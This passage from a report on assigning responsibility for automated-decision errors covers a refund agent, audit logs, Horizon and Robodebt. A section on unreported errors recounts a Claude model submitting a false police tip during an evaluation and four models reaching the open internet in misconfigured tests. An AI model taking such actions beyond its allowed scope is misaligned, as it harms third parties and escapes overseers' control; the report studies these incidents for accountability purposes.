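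Suppose the retailer had sealed its agent's policy file this way and sent the code to a consumer ombudsman. After the coffee machine customer complained, the retailer could not have swapped in a corrected file and claimed that the software firm's agent had ignored it. But the proof would also have shown that the agent applied the same 30-day limit to everyone, which was the problem. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistent rule can still be a bad one, and they don't propose a particular liability regime. They also warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a large language model is likely to be one of them.

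In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) examine how an organisation uses its software as well as the software itself. They borrow from English administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, and much less often whether the decision was right. A judge can check whether an official considered the relevant facts and ignored the irrelevant ones without direct access to the official's thoughts. Similarly, an outsider can often review an automated decision without understanding the model, if the organisation recorded why it bought the system, who tested it, what information went into the decision and what happened afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues call this reviewability.

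Reviewability suits the coffee machine refusal well. An explanation of the model's inner workings would have revealed nothing wrong, because the fault was in how the company passed on, or failed to pass on, a policy change. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where records are missing because people didn't think to keep them.

Kacianka uses structural causal models, which list everything that can vary and give a rule for how each item depends on the others. Kacianka applies one to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted. Uber had also switched off the collision avoidance system that Volvo had built into the car.

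In the simplest version, every variable is true or false. The car changes course (T) if the software (S), the emergency brake (E) or the driver (D) acts:

T = S ∨ E ∨ D

On the night of the crash all three were false, so the car hit her. If S had been true and everything else had stayed the same, the car would have missed her, so Uber's conduct was a cause. By the same test, the driver's inaction was also a cause. Volvo was not, because its brake could not act while Uber kept it off.

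Now suppose the car has no controls for the driver, so that T = S ∨ E. Changing D then makes no difference, and the driver can't fairly answer for the crash. Kacianka observes that this design gives the clearest attribution, but that a manufacturer may prefer to keep a human in the loop because it then doesn't clearly answer for the system's wrong decisions.

A causal model also helps a designer decide what to log. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable to the outcome, the designer can leave that variable out, which saves storage and protects privacy. This is safe only if the diagram is correct. A retailer that assumes customers' names have no effect on refunds, and so doesn't keep them, will have trouble discovering that its agent refuses people with foreign names more often. Drawing the diagram before launch would still have helped with the refund agent, because it would have shown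 that no arrow led from the returns page to the policy file.

These proposals supply evidence about control and knowledge, but someone still has to use it to decide who answers for an error. Cobbe and colleagues and Kacianka offer frameworks and worked examples rather than trials, so it is unknown how much adopting them would help an organisation trace its errors.

### What to record about one refusal

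Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The retailer bought its model ready-made, so its stages look slightly different. For the coffee machine refusal, it would need these records:

| Stage | What to record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The agent's purpose, the contracts, who approved the launch and on what evidence | Retailer | The manager approved the agent after one demonstration |
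| Building and testing | The design, the test cases, the results and the known error rates | Software firm | The agent reads its own policy file, and no test included a policy change |
| Policy changes | The old and new wording, the date, the author and who was told | Retailer | The web team changed 30 days to 60 and told nobody who looked after the agent |
| Decision | The claim, the documents the agent read, the versions of the policy file and the model, the instructions and the result | All three companies, in pieces | The agent applied a 30-day limit to a machine sent back on day 40 |
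| Human approval | What the clerk's screen showed, what she decided and when | Retailer | No person saw the refusal before it went out |
| Complaint | When the customer complained, who looked into it and what changed as a result | Retailer | Whether anyone checked for other customers with the same refusal |

Ordinary logs are weakest on the decision itself. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration or any later processing that shaped the result. Such a log would show a customer's claim followed by a refusal that contradicts the website, and an investigator would probably suspect the model. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. Here, the log omits the version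 of the policy file, which would clear the AI company.

The log also has to show what people did, which may differ from the procedure. A rule requiring a clerk to confirm every refusal above $100 is not evidence that she confirmed a particular one. The model's written explanation can leave out what influenced its answer, so the log should record the explanation as the agent's output, and an investigator should test it like any other claim.

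The retailer should not keep every record. Cobbe and colleagues propose that records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will ask for an account. Forty pages of technical output might satisfy the software firm's engineers, but the customer needs one sentence explaining that the agent applied a 30-day limit. Large stores of records also put customers at risk because they contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the retailer should restrict access and log who views which records.

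### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A log is an ordinary file, and someone with the right access can rewrite it. The people with that access are often the ones whose work an investigation would examine.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry gets a hash, the kind of short code that already links permissions in the delegation chain. The program calculates it from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

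hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function. A toy version shows the effect. Take the previous code (starting from zero), multiply it by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last three digits. Then suppose someone later changes the second refund from $150 to $50:

| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Altered amount | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85 | 085 | $85 | 085 |
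| 2 | $150 | 745 | $50 | 645 |
| 3 | $40 | 255 | $40 | 555 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its code no longer matches, and neither will any code after it. The toy rule is easy to cheat because $1,150 gives the same code as $150. Real hash functions produce much longer codes and make it impractical to find a different entry with the same code.

An insider who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code from the altered entry onwards. To prevent this, the retailer should regularly send the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If it sends one every hour, an insider can secretly rewrite at most the last hour's entries.

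A chain protects whatever the software wrote, including mistakes, such as when the agent misreads the courier's record and logs "no signature". It also doesn't reveal events that the software never logged. The retailer can find payments missing from the log by comparing it with its bank statement. Refused claims don't appear on the statement, so the retailer should also check that every incoming claim has a logged outcome.

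Permanent records can conflict with a customer's right to have her data deleted. The usual solution is to store her message separately and put only its hash in the chain. The hash is calculated from the message and a random number, so that nobody can guess a short message by trying the likely ones. The retailer can then delete the message and the random number without breaking the chain.

### What the AI Act requires, and who has the evidence

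Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act lists specific log entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

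Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Like the oversight duties, these rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit.

The words "under their control" leave a gap. Suppose the retailer lets its agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 86, a customer the agent turns down may be entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As the deployer, the retailer would have to give her that explanation, but it may have only her application and the word "declined". The software firm has the instructions the agent received, and the AI company knows which version of the model was running.

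Piernot considers this a general problem. EU law is getting clearer about which organisation must explain, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

The cheapest remedy is to copy the evidence when the agent makes the decision. The software firm's program already sends the instructions, documents and settings to the model, so it can also write them to the retailer's log, along with whatever version the AI company reports. The contract should specify how long each supplier keeps its logs, how quickly it hands them over, and how much notice it gives before changing the model. A large AI company may refuse to negotiate with a kitchenware shop. In that case, the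 retailer can run the same 50 old claims through the agent every week. A change in the results would at least show roughly when the model began to behave differently.

Six months may be too short, because in England a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. The retailer could delete the full record after, say, a year and keep a short summary of the decision and the rule behind it for the remaining five.

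### The Post Office Horizon case

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, of offences such as theft and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions, so the alleged victim also investigated and prosecuted those cases.

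When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. In 2010 a court sentenced Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison over a shortfall of about £74,000. Sub-postmasters could not examine the software or much of the data behind the figures. Helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having the same trouble.

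In 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by about 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates. The judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or to disclose problems it knew about. Parliament quashed hundreds more in a single Act in 2024.

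A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. The first volume covered the harm people suffered and their compensation, and left who was to blame to a later volume.

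The convictions were false attributions on a very large scale. The sub-postmasters had no control over the software and no way of knowing about its bugs, so they fail two of the four tests for an answerable party. Each false attribution also hid a missed attribution, because once a shortfall was blamed on a sub-postmaster, nobody needed to ask what Fujitsu or the Post Office had done wrong.

The law made this easier. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission criticised it, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence she needed.

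In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. A rule broad enough to cover the Post Office's Horizon system could also cover breathalysers and text messages, and having to prove that each of those works would slow down many ordinary trials. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed that the party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors and how the party manages them. This more targeted approach seems better because it puts the burden on the party that has the information.

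Tamper-proof logs alone would not have saved the sub-postmasters, since a hash chain also preserves an incorrect figure caused by a bug. Logging Fujitsu's remote changes under a separate identity and counting unexplained shortfalls across all branches would have helped more. Before the retailer uses the refund system's records against a clerk, it should similarly show her those records and the list of known faults, and check whether other clerks have the same discrepancies.

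### Tracing one error, step by step

In the other refund error, the agent paid $240 for a parcel that had arrived, although the courier's record shows a signature. An investigation could go through four steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone repairs anything, the manager saves the log, the policy file and the agent's instructions, and asks both suppliers to keep theirs. If the AI company deletes its logs after 30 days, she can't wait for the monthly meeting.
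2. Reconstruct what happened. Her team puts the entries from all three companies in order and runs the same claim through the same versions again.
3. Test what would have prevented the error. The team changes one thing at a time and sees whether the agent still pays.
4. Assign the error. Only now does the team ask which party should have done something differently.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one run proves little. Suppose the AI company had replaced its model in November, and the team runs the claim 100 times in each version:

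| What the team changes | Wrong payments in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Clearer instructions to the agent | 27 |
| The model from before November | 2 |
| A program that blocks payment if the record contains a signature | 0 |

The difference between 30 and 27 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 30 and 2 could not. The new model is much worse at reading this kind of record.

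Who answers for the error still depends on whether the AI company announced the change as it had promised. If it did, and the software firm didn't retest its agent, the firm should explain why. If it didn't, the AI company should explain why. A blocking program would also have prevented the payment, but nobody had agreed to build one.

The last step needs a standard of conduct because almost any party could have done something to prevent the error. The courier could have used a clearer form, and the retailer could have kept its clerks. Kacianka therefore calls a party responsible only if the outcome would not have happened had that party acted normally. In a business, the contracts, written limits and statements of who does what should define what is normal. What is normal also changes over time. Once this investigation has shown that a simple program would stop such payments, a retailer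 that doesn't install one has little excuse if another goes through.

Sometimes the team cannot reconstruct an error, for example because the AI company no longer offers the old model. The team should then record that it could not find the cause rather than guess, since a guess could blame the wrong party. The retailer, as the default party, bears the loss.

### Dividing responsibility when several parties contributed

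Testing for causes by changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. In an example of Kacianka's, Alice is texting at the wheel when Bob runs a red light, and their cars collide. If either driver's carelessness alone would have been enough for a crash, correcting only one of them would not prevent it, so the test would identify neither as a cause.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose that, besides the outdated policy file, a bug in the software firm's code made the agent refuse every return after day 35. Fixing only the file or only the bug would not have gotten the coffee machine customer her refund, so the retailer and the firm could each truthfully say that she would have lost her $240 even without its own error.

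Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern solved this problem in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) by measuring how close each choice came to being decisive. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's choice. For the coffee machine, the refusal depends on the stale file once someone repairs the bug. That is one change, so the retailer scores 1/2, and so does the software firm. A party whose choice was decisive from the start has k = 0 and scores 1. A party that contributed nothing scores 0.

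An uncomfortable implication of this measure is that each approver's score falls as more people approve than are required. Suppose a refund above $1,000 requires two approvals. If exactly two people approve a fraudulent claim, each could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1. If three approve, one of the others would have to withdraw before any given approver became decisive, so each scores 1/2. With five approvers, three others would have to withdraw, so each scores 1/4.

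Extra approvers therefore dilute responsibility, and they may also give each person less reason to read the claim. A retailer that adds a third and fourth signature for safety could end up with four people relying on one another. It can avoid this by making every approval necessary. If one clerk has to confirm the courier's record and another the customer's history, and either can stop the refund, each has a responsibility score of 1.

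The retailer can't use these scores to divide a loss of $1,200, because three approvers at 1/2 each add up to 1.5. The scores also don't account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations she thought possible. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

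An investigator can rarely calculate either number for a real company, because somebody has to decide which changes to count as a single change. The measure is more useful before an error occurs, for comparing two approval procedures.

### Software that looks for the failing agent

When several agents work together, the log of a single task can run to hundreds of steps, which takes a person a long time to read. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the faulty step.

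*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first well-known benchmark for tracing an error to its source. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people identified the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

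Accuracy rose within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model infer a hidden cause, propose the smallest correction and predict how the task would then have gone. This is much like the third step of the manager's investigation, except that the model predicts the result instead of rerunning the task. It found the right step in 47% of failures in automatically generated teams of agents and in 29% of failures in hand-built teams, which are harder to diagnose. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on tasks into which its developers had deliberately introduced faults, so that they knew the right answer. That model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%.

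Those results all date from 2025, and today's models are far stronger, so the percentages don't show what software can do now. A more lasting limitation is that the benchmark defines an error as a wrong step by an agent, and the coffee machine refusal contains none. Every agent involved could have done its job correctly with the file it had. Even a correct answer identifies only a program, such as the sub-agent that makes payments, and the retailer still has to find the company responsible for it.

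Such tools help people decide which part of a long log to read first. At 2025 levels of accuracy, they would often have identified the wrong supplier to bill.

### Errors that nobody reports

An investigation can't begin until someone notices the error. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was supposed to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

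CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police had not known about it until then. They searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Establishing who should answer for the error was easy, since Anthropic had built the model and was running the task. The delay came earlier, because the police had no reason to look for the tip the website had stored, and they depended on the company at fault to discover its own error and tell them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company notified each government agency involved, and describes the real-world impact of this group of incidents as minimal. In Philadelphia,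 the impact was small partly because of a spam filter.

Another Anthropic incident happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, when the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The review found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests. Someone had configured the tests wrongly, so a model told it was in a simulation was acting on real systems. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Investigators could thus use the transcripts to trace the error beyond the models to the people who had set up the tests, which a record of the models' actions alone might not have allowed.

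The January incident also shows the risk of short retention periods. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, might have had nothing left to scan by August.

The retailer can't rely on complaints either, since refused customers may give up. Comparing the policy file with the returns page would show whether the file was out of date, but not which customers it had affected. A program could therefore check each week's refusals against the returns policy on the website on the day of each refusal, and the retailer could use the log to find everyone it still owed a refund.

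## Testing whether the arrangement works

Checking each week's refusals shows the retailer which customers it owes money, but not whether anyone would answer for the next error. The refund agent's pause button may need a password that only a former employee knew, and the complaints form may feed a mailbox that nobody reads. An auditor can find these faults by using the arrangement the way an investigator, an owner or a customer would.

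The auditor shouldn't report to the operations manager, because the audit also tests the manager's work. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual corporate model, in which internal audit reports directly to the board. It warns that auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision, and may struggle with a system that keeps no record of its reasons.

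### An auditor's procedure

1. Trace past decisions. The auditor draws a random sample from the claims that customers sent in. Sampling from the agent's log would miss any claim that never reached the log. For each claim, she works out from the records alone who would have to answer if the decision were wrong, then asks that person. The trace succeeds only if the person accepts the role and can show that they have the power to correct the error.
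2. Plant known errors. Using test accounts, she submits a claim for a "lost" parcel whose courier record shows a signature, or changes the returns period for a test product without telling anyone who looks after the policy file. She records who notices, when, and whom they blame. Anthropic tested its approvers in a similar way, with planted commands.
3. Ask the owner to stop the system. She phones the operations manager at 9 p.m. on a Saturday and times how long it takes until the last payment leaves. If the agent takes no new claims but still pays eight refunds from its queue, it hasn't stopped yet.
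4. Complain as a customer. A volunteer buys a coffee machine, sends it back on day 40 and complains through the website when the agent refuses the refund. The clock runs until she hears from someone who can change the outcome, so an automatic acknowledgement doesn't count.

One director should know about the planted errors in advance, so that the auditor can cancel them if they start to affect real customers.

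The results give four measures. The numbers here are invented:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions traced | Successful traces divided by all traces | 188 of 200, or 94% |
| Share traced to the wrong party | Planted errors blamed on the wrong party, divided by planted errors that staff blamed on anyone | 4 of 16, or 25% |
| Time from error to owner | From the error until the party who can fix its cause knows about it | Median of 3 days, with 4 of 20 planted errors still undetected after 30 days |
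| Share of complaints that reach someone able to change the outcome | Complaints that got there within a set time, divided by all test complaints | 9 of 15, or 60% |

The retailer could report 100% of actions as traced by naming the operations manager for every one, so it also has to measure wrong attributions. These are hard to measure on real errors, because the true cause may be in dispute. They are easier to measure on errors the auditor has planted, because she knows the cause.

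The auditor has to include the four undetected errors when calculating time. Otherwise, the arrangement would look faster the more errors it missed.

### How many traces are enough

If all 100 traces in a sample succeed, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. Suppose a share p of all the agent's decisions can't be traced. The chance that n randomly chosen traces all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

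For p = 3% and n = 100, the formula gives about 4.8%. A system with a 3% failure rate would therefore produce a sample with no failures almost one time in twenty, so the auditor can't rule out rates much below 3% with 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact limit, 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of traces gives an approximate limit.

To show that the failure rate is below 1%, she needs 299 successful traces in a row. If one fails, she needs a larger sample:

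| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Traces needed if none fails | Traces needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

She has to choose the sample size and the number of failures she will accept before she starts. Otherwise she could keep adding traces until the result looked good.

At 15 minutes each, 299 traces take about 75 hours. The agent decides 5,000 claims a month, so a 1% failure rate would leave 50 customers a month with a decision that nobody answers for. Testing for a 0.1% rate would take almost 3,000 traces, which few retailers would pay for.

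A random sample also contains mostly correct decisions. In a month with 100 errors among 5,000 claims, 299 traces would include about six errors. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from complaints and known errors, where people have a reason to deny responsibility. The 20 planted errors are also a small sample. Even if staff caught all of them, they could still be missing up to 14% of such errors.

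The formula applies only to the period she sampled. If a software update in March puts all the agent's payments under a shared login, every trace will fail from then on, regardless of the results from February. The retailer should repeat a small test after each major change.

### What public registers can and can't show

Some governments require their departments to publish who is responsible for an automated system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making puts the duty on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or on another person named by the head of the department. According to a member of parliament on openparliament.ca, the directive requires an impact assessment that rates each system from level 1 (the lowest impact) to level 4. The department must publish the result and update it when the system's function or scope changes.

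Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool, including its purpose, technical details, risks, human oversight and senior responsible owner. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the standard is compulsory for government departments and for public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact directly with people.

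Making the standard compulsory clearly increased the number of published records. The government first published the standard in November 2021. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), from Data in government, counts 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments.

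The 125 records can't show a compliance rate without an independent count of the tools in use. When a member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to the same collection of records (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). A tool that a department overlooked would be missing from both the records and the list of tools that need a record. Ministers have also given confusing figures for the number of records. One told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70, and another said in November that there were "over 36".

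An auditor could find tools missing from a department's register by taking a random sample of letters the department has sent to citizens, asking whether software influenced each decision, and looking for the matching record. An audit that starts from the register, for example by phoning a tool's named owner and asking how to stop the tool, can test only the entries already in it.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has made wider recommendations on the government's use of AI. By May 2026, most deadlines for carrying them out had moved from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

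Companies that sell agents don't have to fill in such a template. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents and found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. A retailer choosing between two agents may therefore have to measure their error rates itself.

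Companies that use agents may not know how many they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had let staff without technical training create thousands of agents, which often ran with their creators' access rights. The specialists feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks when no human owner is there to switch them off. Nearly all the specialists wanted to begin with an inventory of agents and their owners.

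In the survey, 76% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. That measures what they want, but it is weak evidence of what their companies have. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have an interest in the problem being large. Their advice to make an inventory is still sound, because an auditor needs a list to draw a random sample from.

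### Who owned Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued unlawful debts to welfare recipients, had several owners. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy. Each department had its own minister and top official. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved the scheme's development in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved the scheme a month later.

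The scheme's central flaw was that it often spread a year's pay evenly across the year, although Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging turns her A$13,000 into A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the scheme would claim that she owed A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, when she actually owed nothing.

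By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 people. This figure comes from the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Together with a summary of the full report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the overview shows how many people raised the alarm:

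| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| 2014 | An analysis at Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand | Work on the proposal sped up |
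| 2015 | About 60% of the people in a pilot didn't respond to the department | Staff drafted a briefing for the department's head but didn't send it |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | The minister had some technical problems fixed and kept averaging |
| January 2017 | A compliance officer emailed her concerns to the department's head | The head failed to engage with them, in the commission's view |
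| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging of this kind | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | In November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

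The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated in early 2017 and could have ended the scheme. The commission found that officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation. In April the Ombudsman reported that he was satisfied with the accuracy of the debts, given the information available. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. A forum that gets a false account can protect the actor it is supposed to question.

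### Who eventually answered

The public bore the cost before the government did. In May 2020, more than five years after its own lawyers first raised doubts, the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts of A$1.751 billion.

It took much longer for any individual to answer. In 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission reopened the matter. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the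 Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired. The commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions they made to it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

Those findings came almost exactly eleven years after the Cabinet committee's approval, and people still disagree about who was responsible. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why a proposal that had needed a new law in February no longer needed one in March. The anti-corruption commission disagreed and found no breach of honesty or good faith on his part. His portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and ministers had to rely on their departments' assurances.

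The two bodies asked different questions, since a minister can fail to check something without being corrupt. But a minister who approves 51 proposals in a few weeks may have examined very few of them, as may a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds in a morning.

Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, instead puts much of the responsibility on senior leaders and on the heads of the departments' legal divisions, who didn't pass on their staff's doubts. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government, who were political opponents of the government that issued the response.

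### Which design steps would have helped

Naming an owner would have changed little by itself. The scheme had two ministers and two department heads, and most of the people who could have stopped it wanted the savings. The government estimated that the whole package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Linking each debt to an authorisation wouldn't have helped either. The links would have correctly traced each debt notice to a decision by Cabinet's own committee. But the document the committee had approved left something out, and checking that the signature was valid wouldn't have revealed the omission.

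In 2017 the minister partly tried human approval of each debt by adding a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterward.

Requiring someone independent to approve the plan would probably have worked. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have blocked the scheme unless Parliament changed the law. The lawyers at Social Services had given good advice, but the people who wrote the proposal controlled whether the committee saw it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should go to ministers along with the proposal. The government had put this into practice by February 2026.

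Limiting the system's scope would also have worked if someone outside the department had enforced the limit. A rule against issuing any debt until an employer or the recipient had confirmed the fortnightly figures would have blocked the false debts. The department had little reason to adopt such a rule itself, because it would also have removed much of the expected saving.

Good records would have helped recipients more than officials. The government eventually gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, which made it possible to reconstruct who knew what. But the debt notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt, so few recipients could see what to challenge. When recipients won at the tribunal, the department corrected their debts but kept averaging income for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite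 them.

This suggests that the retailer should count the complaints that reach someone who can change the rule, as well as those that reach someone who can refund the customer.

Testing could have exposed Robodebt at almost no cost. If 95% of averaged debts differ from the correct amount, the chance that two debts picked at random are both right is 1 in 400. Some of the differences may have been small, but anyone who recalculated a handful of debts by hand would have seen the problem. Human Services had done this analysis before the scheme began, but it had no rule, fixed in advance, that such a result would stop the launch.

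The department also defended itself by publicising that about 80% of its initial letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. Neither figure shows how many of the debts were correct. The refund agent's manager would make the same mistake if she counted every uncontested refusal as correct.

The Royal Commission also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. That body would need access to the department's files, because the Ombudsman's experience shows that an investigator can do little with only what officials choose to send. Commissioner Catherine Holmes doubted that reforms alone would be enough, because she thought that whether something similar can happen again depends on the will of the government of the day.

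### The comparisons nobody has made

Robodebt shows how an arrangement can fail, but one scheme can't show how much any design step reduces errors in general. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without the step, and there seems to be no such study. The evaluations of Britain's regime for senior bankers relied mainly on self-reports. Britain's Government Digital Service evaluated its transparency records in March 2026, but its *Working in the open* describes a study of public understanding and trust, which doesn't show whether people get wrong decisions corrected more often because a record exists.

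A software firm that supplies refund agents to 40 retailers could test the arrangement by giving 20 of the retailers, chosen at random, a named owner, enforced limits and full records. The other 20 would get the same package six months later. Independent reviewers would then recheck a random sample of claims from both groups. They couldn't use the retailers' own error counts, because better records would reveal more errors and make the improved arrangement look worse.

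To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the reviewers would need about 2,300 claims per group, and more if error rates vary a lot between retailers. Reviewing that many claims is affordable. Measuring redress is harder, because 2,300 claims would contain only about 46 errors in one group and 23 in the other. Comparing how many of the affected customers got their money back, and how quickly, would take a sample several times larger. Comparing attribution is harder still, since reviewers would have to agree on who should answer for each error before they could count the wrong attributions.
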